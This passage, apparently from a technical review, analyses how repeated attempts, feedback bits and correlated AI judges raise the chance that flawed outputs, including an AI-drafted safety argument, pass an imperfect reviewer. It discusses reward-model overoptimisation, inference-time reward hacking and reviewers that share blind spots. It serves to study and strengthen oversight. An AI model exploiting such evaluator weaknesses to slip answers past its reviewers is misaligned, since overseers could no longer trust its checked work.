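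Against an ordinary leaderboard, the error from this attack grows with the square root of the number of submissions. The Ladder's error grows much more slowly, as a power of the logarithm of that number. Each success raises the score that the next guess has to beat, so very few random guesses succeed and the participant has few successes to combine. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, later proved a better guarantee for a randomized version.

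The guarantee weakens if someone uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of hidden data the Ladder is known to need for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

Bertran and colleagues tested an even stricter version on AI agents that used Claude Opus. The agents trained models on eight datasets and learned only whether each new model beat the best one so far. Fifty such replies could carry 50 bits. But with at most seven improvements, always counting the first model as one, only about 14 million histories can lead to the seventh, which is 23.7 bits. With 5,000 test examples, that was few enough bits to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the measured accuracy was within 4.7 percentage points of the true figure.

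### How much one observed bit can unlock

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, asked more generally whether a system that observes one more bit about its environment can apply at most one more bit of optimisation. He measured optimisation by how much someone could learn about the system's goal from the outcome.

In a simple case, observing one bit gives a system one bit of control. Suppose the system guesses whether a hidden coin is heads or tails, and a lamp lights up if the guess is right. The system has no control over the lamp until it sees the coin, after which it can turn the lamp on or off as it likes.

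Wentworth then found a counterexample, building on suggestions from commenters. A 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a million-bit message. A system that doesn't know the password has almost no chance of guessing it, so it controls about a billionth of a bit on average. If it observes the 50 bits, it controls a million. In a smaller example from the discussion, a lock opens only for even numbers or only for odd numbers. Observing the one bit that tells which kind it is roughly doubles the system's control. The best answer was that there is no fixed limit on how much control one observed bit can add. Wentworth suspected that there might still be a limit relative to what the system could do without the observation.

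This is consistent with the rule that a c-bit comment multiplies the risk by at most 2^c, because the two results measure different things. Observing the password raises the system's chance of opening the lock from one in 2^50, the chance of guessing correctly, to certainty, which is exactly 50 bits. The million bits come from what the lock was protecting.

In review, too, the number of bits in the comments limits how much more likely a false pass becomes, but not how much harm the accepted answer can do. If a false pass on the company's safety argument leads to the release of a dangerous model, a single informative comment could greatly increase the expected harm.

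### Keeping the comments useful

The obvious objection is that revision depends on comments. An AI that receives only "rejected" has to guess what to fix, and a cap of two or three attempts would rule out most ordinary editing.

*AppliedScientist* (2026) provides evidence for this objection. It describes an AI system that revises scientific papers in response to an AI reviewer. The reviewer's average score was 5.37 for the original papers and 6.53 for the best revision of each. Scores improved much less when the system received the same general instruction to review its own work each round, without the reviewer's comments. A separate AI reviewer also gave the revised papers higher scores, which *AppliedScientist* interprets as a real gain in quality. This is reasonable evidence that the revisions didn't rely on tricks that work on only one reviewer, but the two reviewers could still share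 blind spots.

A higher score is weaker evidence of improvement when it comes from the reviewer who wrote the comments. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), papers that AI reviewers had rejected scored 0.3 to 0.4 points higher after one revision, and after two rounds the reviewers had accepted every paper written by an AI. In *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026), an AI made only cosmetic changes to 984 papers over ten rounds, using comments from the same model. Scores rose for 36% of the papers and fell for 22%. When the reviewer scored the unedited papers again, scores rose for 27% and fell for 28%, so much of the apparent improvement was noise. *Review Arcade* did not test whether a human or a different model would also prefer the edited papers.

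One solution is to have one person comment and another decide. The first reviewer can write as many comments as they like over ten rounds, and a fresh reviewer then reads only the final draft. If the first reviewer's comments reveal nothing about the second reviewer's errors, the final decision counts as one attempt. If the second reviewer rejects the draft and the company brings in another fresh reviewer after each revision, the risk after K such decisions is at most K × f. This would help the company only if the new reviewer knew to ask whether the five experiments share an assumption.

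*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes using a new evaluator from using new test cases. A second evaluator can find flaws that the first one misses, but if both use the same test cases, neither will detect an answer that works only on those cases. The paper also warns that detailed critiques can carry test cases and expected answers into the revised work almost word for word. A developer who worries about both problems needs a new evaluator and new cases.

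Another solution is to shorten the comments. In experiments by Bertran and colleagues, agents that learned only whether they had improved did as well as agents that saw full scores, on all eight datasets. But those agents could try many models and keep what worked. An AI couldn't learn from a one-bit reply that its safety argument cites a test nobody ran. A reviewer with a very good check can choose how to use the available bits. If f is one in a million and the tolerated risk is 1%, the reviewer could allow 13 attempts with one-bit comments, or two attempts with one comment chosen from 8,192 possibilities.

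A short summary can also filter out what an AI has learned about a particular check. Bertran and colleagues had fresh agents try to reproduce other agents' results from brief descriptions, without access to the data that had guided the search. Descriptions of 32 tokens were enough in 38 of 41 cases. They then gave the original agents direct access to the validation data used for scoring and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the agents' scores were more than 10% better than on unseen data. Even with 128-token descriptions, the fresh agents failed to match the original scores at all 38 of these checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64. A reviewer could do something similar by condensing ten rounds of comments into two sentences and asking a fresh AI for a new draft, although the experiments did not test this on written arguments.

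The third solution is to give full feedback from one check and keep a second one hidden. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can improve language models, does this with two sets of questions. The agents see detailed results on the first set, including where the model went wrong, and the developers use the second set only after the final round. A model that improves on the first set but not the second has adapted to the feedback without becoming more capable.

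An AI agent may be able to find a hidden check by searching files or the internet. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) recommends cutting off internet access, restricting which files the agent can open, or leaving the test data out of its working directory. In the paper's study of economic forecasts, the researchers assembled the final test data only after the agent had finished, so the agent could not have found it.

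*AgentEvolver* (2026) warns that a hidden test stops being independent evidence once its results influence another revision. In one session, AI agents developed a trading strategy that lost 15.7% on held-out data, while buying and holding gained 47.7%. If the developers had adjusted the strategy in response to that result, they would have needed new data to test it again.

A hidden check can be reused after a few failures if the feedback to the AI is limited strictly enough. If the developers report only that the draft failed, and stop at the first pass, there is still only one possible sequence of drafts, so using the check K times multiplies the risk by at most K. A final check with a false-pass rate of one in 1,000 could therefore reject nine drafts and still judge a tenth, with a total risk of at most 1%. This works only if the people who run the check keep its reasons from the AI and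 from anyone who advises the AI, because after even one explanation, later drafts could depend on more than the fact that the last one failed.

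## Experiments: when more attempts make the result worse

In several experiments, researchers have measured the point at which more selection lowers true quality. To do this, they needed to know the true quality of every answer, which the company's reviewer doesn't know. Some used a large AI model in place of human judgement, and others used mathematics or programming tasks with known solutions.

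### A model in place of human judges

In the best-known experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how far a developer can optimise for a reward model before true quality falls (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022). Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the true quality.

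The gold model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, which supplied the proxy scores. These had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters then generated N answers to each question, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest.

The winner's proxy score kept rising with N, but its average gold score rose at first and then fell. The gold score closely followed this formula:

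gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence in nats, and the gold score is zero for an average unselected answer. The coefficient α describes how quickly selection helps at first, and β describes how quickly the benefit wears off.

The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 attempts, or about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to 60,000 attempts, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it to all the results afterward.

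The curve is an average over many questions, and results for single questions can look quite different. One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The winner of ten attempts was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The winner of 100 attempts described a tornado and scored −0.34, while the winner of 30,000 described a pothole and scored 0.55. The gold model, which is only a stand-in for human judgement, therefore scored the pothole answer higher than the usual one.

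### From the peak to a number of attempts

The gold score peaks where a small increase in d no longer changes it. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero when:

d = α / (2β)

Squaring this gives the KL divergence at the peak, and solving ln N − (N−1)/N for that divergence gives the number of attempts, N. If α is four times β, for example, the peak is at d = 2, where the divergence is 4 nats, or 5.8 bits. Best-of-N reaches it at about 147 attempts.

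| α divided by β | d at the peak | KL divergence at the peak, bits | Attempts at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 25 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 147 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 9.0 | 1,400 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 13.0 | 22,000 |

These ratios are examples, but the result is sensitive to them. Raising the ratio from 4 to 5 multiplies the best number of attempts by almost ten.

Overestimating the ratio is much worse than underestimating it. Suppose the ratio is really 2, but a user believes it is 4 and makes 147 attempts. The formula then gives a gold score of zero, so the winner is no better on average than a single attempt. If the ratio is really 4, but the user believes it is 2 and makes six attempts, they still get about three quarters of the largest possible gain. Someone who doesn't know the ratio should therefore choose a low cap.

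A user has to measure α and β separately for each proxy. In the experiment, both changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, and β was smaller for larger models. Training the reward model on more comparisons also raised the gold scores and reduced the later decline, but the pattern was less regular. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for this effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance.

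### Why a useful score stops helping

Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may reward length even in answers that are already too long. Ordinary random error can't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues show that if true quality and the proxy's errors are independent and normally distributed, true quality keeps rising with the proxy score, though more slowly.

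Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give a simple example in terms of ranks. An answer's rank u is again the share of the base policy's answers with a lower proxy score. In the example, true quality is proportional to u^12 × (1 − u). It rises with the proxy score until rank 0.92, then drops to zero at the very top. The average true quality of the best of N is then proportional to:

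N / ((N + 12) × (N + 13))

The winner's average quality is highest at 12 and 13 attempts, which tie. By 156 attempts, the winner is no better than a single attempt. If quality started to fall at rank 0.99 instead, so that only the top 1% of answers were affected, the best number would be 99 or 100. In this family of examples, the best number of attempts is about one divided by the share of answers ranked above the point where quality starts to fall.

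*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes best-of-N, for questions with right and wrong answers, as a contest between the right answers and the wrong ones. The user gets a right answer only if the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. With few attempts, the average score of each group matters most, but with many attempts the extreme scores matter most, and these depend on how widely each group's scores are spread.

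Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores and right answers score higher on average. If wrong answers have a wider spread, accuracy first rises and eventually falls towards zero. The best wrong answer typically catches up with the best right one at about this number of attempts:

exp(m² / (2w²))

m is the difference between the two averages, and w is the difference between the two standard deviations. If m is 1 point, the groups are even at about 7 attempts when w is 0.5, and at about 3,000 when w is 0.25. This crossover is a rough guide to when more attempts start to make the result worse, and accuracy may not peak exactly there.

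More attempts don't always end in a decline. Yano and colleagues distinguish four patterns:

| Effect of a second attempt | Group with the highest scores after very many attempts | Accuracy as attempts increase |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | Right answers | Typically keeps improving |
| Hurts | Right answers | Falls, then improves |
| Helps | Wrong answers | Improves, then falls |
| Hurts | Wrong answers | Typically keeps falling |

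If scores are normally distributed, accuracy keeps improving with more attempts when right answers have a higher average score than wrong ones and both have the same spread. Tests on real reward-model scores were consistent with the theory. A fixed cap would therefore deprive a user of correct answers in some cases without preventing any harm. But the improvement can be slow. With a perfect check, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the number of attempts grows, whereas with an imperfect score it may shrink only as a power of that number.

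### Finding the turning point in advance

Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune, a method that uses a sample of answers to find the best number of attempts. The user needs both the proxy score and the true quality of each answer in the sample, but only has to collect them once.

Around N attempts, an extra attempt makes answers above rank e^(−1/N) more likely to be chosen and all others less likely. At ten attempts, that threshold is 0.905. HedgeTune looks for the N at which the true quality gained above the threshold equals the true quality lost below it. It can also tune β, the setting in soft best-of-N that controls how strongly the choice favours high scores.

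The best number of attempts is easy to find if true quality has only one turning point as attempts increase. This holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that it holds for any true quality with upper and lower limits, which is too broad. Suppose an answer is good only if its proxy rank is between 0.6 and 0.8 or in the top one in 10,000. The chance of selecting a good answer rises to 30% at three attempts, falls to 1.3% at twenty, and exceeds 99.9% at 100,000. A user should therefore check the whole measured curve before relying on a single peak.

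In one experiment, the researchers generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post with Pythia-1.4B and deliberately made the proxy misleading for the top-scoring ones. Even when the proxy was misleading for only the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-N did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-N from around 50 attempts onwards.

A second experiment used naturally imperfect proxies. The researchers trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons made by a larger one, and in some cases made a quarter of the comparisons wrong. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 questions. The rise and fall in true quality was more pronounced when the training comparisons were few or contained mistakes. Some proxies lowered true quality from the start, so the best number of attempts was one. With others, true quality stayed level or fell over a wide range of N and then improved at high N,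 similar to the second pattern in the table above.

Yano and colleagues propose a way to stop early without knowing which answers are right. Their method fits two overlapping normal distributions to the proxy scores, treats the higher one as the right answers, and calculates when the wrong answers will catch up as attempts increase. It assumes that right answers tend to score higher, which is what the user most needs to check. If a judge systematically prefers a particular mistake, the higher group could consist of wrong answers.

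*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) studies how often the judge picks the better of two answers. It measures success by the *win rate*, the chance that the selected answer is better than a fresh attempt, with ties counting as half. The paper proves that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal for the win rate if the judge rarely misorders two ordinary answers. Earlier theory by Huang and colleagues had found best-of-N suboptimal, but it measured success by average true quality and the judge's accuracy by the squared error of its scores.

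The condition on N is essential. Suppose one answer in 200 is terrible but gets the highest scores, and the judge ranks all other answers perfectly. The judge then misorders only about 1% of pairs. The win rate peaks at 87% with 14 attempts, then falls to 60% at 100 and about 1% at 1,000. A pair seldom includes a terrible answer, so the judge's accuracy on pairs looks excellent, but a batch of 1,000 almost always includes at least one, and the judge picks it.

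Sriraman and Block also offer a variant of best-of-N whose guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. It sets a limit M in advance and penalises selection by how much probability it gives answers in excess of M times their original probability. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1/M of answers stays within this limit. The guarantee supports limiting how much more likely any answer can become, but the user still has to tune the strength of the penalty.

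### Keeping the attempts and changing the score

A user can also reduce the harm by lowering the scores of unusual answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) did this by training a second neural network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. The network predicts poorly for answers unlike its training data, so the size of its error indicates how unusual an answer is. Their method, called caution, subtracts a penalty based on that error from the proxy score.

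The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, with up to 512 attempts per question. The tasks came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning). The table gives the accuracy at the best number of attempts, then at 512.

| Score used for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
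| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and raised the peak. It also helped on the other two tasks, although the researchers had trained the second network only on answers to GSM8K questions.

Using the penalty alone means choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model's score. This gave the best results on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, so using the score made results worse on those benchmarks. The experiment is therefore better evidence that caution protects against a poor reward model than that it improves a good one. Caution could also reject a correct answer because it is unusual, which would matter for research questions where the usual answer is wrong.

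The method also produced lower accuracy when its network learned to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's internal representation. With a similar penalty strength, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 attempts was 74.9% using the random network and 81.0% using the reward model.

### Pass-or-fail checks in programming

With a pass-or-fail check, a larger retry cap does harm when wrong answers pass on questions that would otherwise have had no accepted answer. Stroebl and colleagues measured this with HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks.

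They generated 200 programs per task with each model. They used the standard HumanEval tests to decide which programs to accept, and a much larger set of tests to determine which were correct. They went through the programs in random order and accepted the first that passed the standard tests within K attempts. An accepted program earned 1 point if it was correct and lost a set number of points if it failed the larger set. If no program passed within K attempts, the score was 0. They repeated this 1,000 times in different orders and averaged the results.

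When the penalty for a false pass was four points, the best cap was five attempts or fewer for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When there was no penalty, further attempts did no harm. When the penalty was high enough, the best cap was zero attempts, so the user would have done better not to use the model.

The researchers' model of easy and hard tasks for Llama 3.1 8B shows why. The table gives the chances for each attempt, assuming all earlier attempts failed the tests.

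| Attempt | Chance of a correct pass | Chance of a false pass | Correct passes for each false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 26% | 19% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 15% | 21% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 13% | 22% | 0.6 |

A user should continue only while the ratio in the last column is above the number of correct answers needed to offset one false pass. If that number is 4, the user should stop after one attempt, and if it is 1, after two. If it is 10, even the first attempt isn't worth making. If it is 0.5, the user should never stop, because the ratio levels off at about 0.6.

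These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current models are far more capable. The cap of five is specific to the older models and to HumanEval. A current model could face the same trade-off on tasks as hard for it as HumanEval was for Llama.

Weak tests caused much of the problem. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis, more than a tenth of the programs that passed the standard tests were wrong. The false passes also tended to be worse in other ways, such as not following instructions for naming variables.

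Stroebl and colleagues found that a passing program was more likely to be wrong if it came from a weaker model. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* replicated a link between ability and false passes on three sets of programming tasks (HumanEval, MBPP and CodeContests), but it measured the false-pass rate, the share of wrong programs that pass, which was higher for stronger models. Both findings can be true because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs. The retry cap δ/f depends on the false-pass rate, so a user who switches to a stronger model should measure that rate again, since the old cap may be too high.

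### Solutions that took longer to find

Rao and colleagues tested their theory on real solutions. They grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts an AI needed before a solution passed an automatic check, then asked human experts and two AI judges to examine a sample of the passing solutions.

| Attempts needed | Wrong according to human experts | Wrong according to DS-R1-Qwen-32B | Wrong according to Qwen2.5-72B-IT |
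|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

The share of false passes rose with the number of attempts, according to all three. Their formula puts the odds of an error at n × f to 1, where n is the number of attempts and f is the false-pass rate, and it fits the human results reasonably well. With f at 15% and n at the middle of each group's range, it predicts error rates of 23%, 34% and 49% for the three groups.

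Both AI judges reported far fewer errors than the experts did. Each reported at most half as many in every group, except that the better judge reported more than half as many in the middle group. A developer who used either judge to estimate the false-pass rate would have set the cap too high.

The harm to training was less clear. The researchers trained models on pairs made up of one passing and one failing solution, drawing between 2 and 16 attempts per problem. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks changed as follows:

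| Model | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7% | 21.1% | 20.6% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.7% | 56.5% | 56.9% | 56.9% |

More attempts made the Llama model slightly worse and Qwen3-4B slightly better, and hardly affected Qwen3-8B. With the same number of training pairs in every condition, the Llama model's accuracy was between 21.3% and 21.4% regardless of the number of attempts.

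They also changed 20% of the answers used by the check to a false answer, "0". With 16 attempts, the AI produced a solution matching the false answer 28.1% of the time, compared with 4.3% with two attempts. Yet after four rounds of training, the model that used 16 attempts was more accurate than the one that used two (19.1% against 12.7%). More attempts produced many more false passes but also more correct solutions, and in this test the benefit outweighed the harm.

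### Did the number of bits predict the turning point?

For a fixed proxy and a fixed method of selection, bits were a good guide. Gao and colleagues used them to predict results beyond 1,000 attempts. They also found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence when they replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers with a 6-billion-parameter one, even though the larger model started with better answers and gained less from selection. If this holds more widely, a user could keep the same cap after moving to a larger AI, as long as the judge stays the same. However, the researchers tested only two sizes, and the programming results suggest that a test suite's false-pass rate can change with the AI.

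Bits were a poor basis for comparing different methods. Reinforcement learning took a much higher KL divergence than best-of-N, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores.

The quality of the score mattered more than the number of bits. In the experiments with caution, choosing among 512 answers was always 9 bits by the log N measure, but accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard was 1.7% with the reward model and 22.1% with the penalty alone. The theoretical formulas also depend on the quality of the score. In the curve from Gao and colleagues, the KL divergence at the peak depends on the square of α/β, and in the formula from Yano and colleagues, the log of the crossover number depends on the square of m/w. Both ratios describe how well the score separates good answers from bad ones, and neither can be calculated from a record of attempts.

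The kind of question also mattered, even with the same AI and reward model. Accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points on GSM8K, 3 on MATH-500 and 16 on BIG-Bench Hard between the best number of attempts and 512. To find the turning point, a user therefore needs a sample of questions like the ones they will ask, with answers whose true quality is known. The company has no such sample of safety arguments, so it can't find the turning point for its own reviewer.

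## Measurements: attempts and reviewers that repeat the same mistakes

Ten attempts at a question give the user fewer than ten independent chances of a correct answer if the AI keeps failing for the same reason. A second reviewer adds little if they overlook the same mistakes as the first. Researchers have measured three kinds of repetition: the AI fails repeatedly on questions that are hard for it, it often gives nearly the same answer when asked a question twice, and reviewers tend to accept the same wrong answers. Each has a different effect on the risk that a user calculates from the number of attempts.

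### Questions the AI keeps getting wrong

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, by Srinivasan Iyengar, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 61% of the MATH problems when given ten attempts at each. Its average success rate per attempt was 27%, so it would have solved about 96% if every attempt had an independent 27% chance of success on every problem.

The *effective number of attempts* is the number of independent attempts that would succeed as often as the attempts actually made. If every problem had a 27% success rate, n independent attempts would solve a share 1 − 0.73^n of them. Setting this equal to 0.61, the share the ten attempts solved, gives n = ln 0.39 / ln 0.73 = 3.0. The ten attempts were therefore equivalent to three independent ones, or 1.6 bits of selection instead of 3.3.

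The attempts came from *Large Language Monkeys*, for which Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) generated 10,000 solutions to each of 128 problems. Their results allow the same calculation for larger numbers of attempts.

| Attempts per problem | Problems with at least one correct answer | Effective number of attempts | log₂ of attempts | log₂ of effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
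| 100 | 82.9% | 5.6 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 98.4% | 13.2 | 13.3 | 3.7 |

The effective number describes how much the retries help, and a user should not put it into the formula for the retry cap. On a problem the AI can't solve, every attempt is another chance of a false pass. If the false-pass rate is 2%, ten attempts produce a wrong accepted answer 18% of the time, compared with 6% for three attempts.

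Assuming that all questions are equally hard therefore leads a user to underestimate the risk of accepting a wrong answer. Suppose a check accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. If Llama had a 27% success rate on every MATH problem, about 5% of the accepted answers would be wrong. But Llama almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, and within ten attempts the check accepts a wrong answer to about 8 of those. It accepts a correct answer to at most 78 problems, so at least 9% of the accepted answers are wrong.

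Models tend to fail on the same problems, so switching to another model helps less than it would if their failures were independent. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B. On 38 of the 128 problems, each model succeeded less than 5% of the time. With independent failures, dividing the attempts between the two models would have raised the share of problems solved by 5 percentage points, but the actual gain was 1.6. The same pattern appears in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults for AI agents to repair. Each of 175 submitted systems failed to repair the same 26 faults.

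### Answers that come up again

Even on a single question, the number of attempts can be much larger than the number of different answers. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed 256 attempts by a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, at each of 500 MATH problems. The median effective number of answers was about 13, where the effective number is one divided by the chance that two attempts give the same answer.

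The attempts were still independent. Across five separate runs, the model's success rate on a given problem varied barely more than it would by chance. Rolls of a loaded die are also independent, even though most of them show a six.

When an AI repeats its answers, counting attempts overstates the risk of a false pass. Suppose a test suite has a one-in-1,000 chance of accepting any particular wrong answer, and the AI gives the same wrong answer ten times. The suite returns the same result each time, so the risk stays at one in 1,000 instead of rising to nearly one in 100. The KL divergence levels off for the same reason when answers repeat. If a check always gives the same result for the same answer, the user can apply the cap to the number of different answers instead of the number of attempts.

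This is less safe with a human reviewer and long drafts. Two drafts can make the same flawed argument in different words, and a reviewer who rejected it once might accept it later. Each rereading gives the flaw another chance to pass, so the user should count every attempt.

Because attempts repeat the same mistakes, agreement among them is also weak evidence that they are right. In the data that Bay and Yearick analysed, at least one of the 256 attempts was correct on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct on only 45%. More attempts make the most common answer more certain to win a vote, even if it is wrong. Brown and colleagues found that extra attempts helped little when voting or reward models chose the answer. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the best accuracy of these methods only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

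Some training methods increase the repetition. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs and measured how similar the programs were with JPlag, a tool for detecting plagiarism in code. When training rewarded each correct program separately, the programs became more alike on 57% of the tasks and less alike on 36%, though the average change was small. Adding a reward for programs that differed from one another reduced the repetition and usually raised the success rate. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports a related loss in five other kinds of task. At every model size tested, training reduced the number of additional correct solutions found in eight attempts. A company that moves to a newly trained model may therefore get fewer different ideas from ten drafts than before.

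### The limit that still holds

The risk is at most K × f even if the attempts aren't independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

Suppose f is one in 1,000 and the AI makes ten attempts at a question it can't answer. If all ten answers are identical and the check is consistent, the risk is 0.1%. If the answers are independent, it is 0.996%. If the AI makes a different kind of mistake each time and the check misses only one kind, at most one answer can pass, and the risk is exactly 1%, which is still within the limit.

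However, f has to be accurate for the specific question, because the check can be weak on some questions even when its average f is low. In the extreme case where the check accepts every wrong answer to a question, the first wrong answer passes, so a cap of one is no safer than a cap of ten.

In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four AI models from different families answered 198 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and unanimously gave a wrong answer six times. On inspection, four of these were genuine shared errors, each caused by a convention or rule of thumb that all the models had applied. In one, they all made the same modelling assumption in a chemistry calculation and got the same wrong number. A user who accepted only unanimous answers would be wrong on about 2% of such questions, which exceeds a tolerated risk of 1% before any retries. On 530 mathematics problems, the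 models were never unanimously wrong.

The company's safety argument may be a case of this sort. If the AI always treats the five experiments as separate evidence, the reviewer will accept the first draft with no other faults.

### When a vote among judges makes things worse

A user who distrusts one AI judge can ask several and accept the answer if most of them approve. Iyengar tested this with eight judges that had rated answers written by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems got approval from at least six judges.

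A vote strengthens whatever most judges already believe. If each judge has a 75% chance of accepting a certain wrong answer, a large panel will accept it almost every time. If each has only a 5% chance, a large panel will almost never accept it. The same happens with correct answers, so the effect on the accepted answers depends on both. Let F₁ and T₁ be the chances that one judge accepts a wrong answer and a correct one, and let Fₖ and Tₖ be the chances that a majority of k judges does. With many attempts at a question, the vote lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct if:

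Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁

The vote does harm when it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones.

An example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows how adding judges can make accepted answers less accurate. An AI is right 40% of the time. Every judge accepts the same 90% of the correct answers, so voting doesn't change which of those are accepted. Of the wrong answers, 60% have a 75% chance of fooling each judge, and the rest have a 5% chance. One judge accepts 47% of the wrong answers, and 56% of all the accepted answers are correct. A very large panel accepts 60% of the wrong answers, and only 50% of all the accepted answers are correct.

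If each judge instead had a 60% chance of accepting any given correct answer, a large panel would accept nearly all the correct answers. The share of accepted answers that are correct would rise from 46% to 53%, even though the panel would also accept more wrong answers than a single judge.

Iyengar compared a single verdict from a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such verdicts. On MATH-500, the vote raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and that of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The condition for harm held on 61% of the problems, but the average effect was close to zero. On GPQA, the vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct ones by 7%. With 64 attempts per question, the vote increased the share answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points. So a user can't tell whether a vote will help without first measuring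 how the judges err on similar questions.

Judges from different companies can still make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped.

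Kohli expresses the overlap as an effective number of votes, using a formula from survey statistics:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ at 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above 1/ρ, or 2.6.

Bay and Yearick apply this formula to attempts, but their result measures how precisely a sample reveals the AI's average accuracy, which is different from the effective number of attempts defined above. The 10,000 attempts per MATH problem are worth 13 for finding at least one correct answer, but only about two for estimating average accuracy, because a user learns more about the average by trying new problems.

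### How much a second reviewer adds

In the running example, the check accepts one wrong answer in 1,000 and the tolerated risk is 1%, so the δ/f rule allows 10 attempts. Suppose the user adds a second reviewer that, tested alone, also accepts one wrong answer in 1,000, and keeps only drafts that pass both. The new cap depends on how often both accept the same wrong answer, as with the two checks that each fail once in 128.

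| Second reviewer's false-pass rate on answers that fooled the first | Wrong answers that pass both | Cap | Cap in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (independent) | 1 in a million | 10,000 | 13.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 | 20 | 4.3 |
| Always | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 3.3 |

An independent second reviewer adds 10 bits, but one who passes half of the wrong answers that fooled the first adds only 1. In the second case, a user who multiplied the two false-pass rates without checking for overlap would allow 10,000 attempts when the cap should be 20. If the AI can't answer the question, 10,000 attempts would almost certainly produce a false pass.

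For AI judges, a figure of one half is realistic. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. This means that when one is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. If the same held for rarer mistakes, the second judge would raise the cap from 10 to 16.

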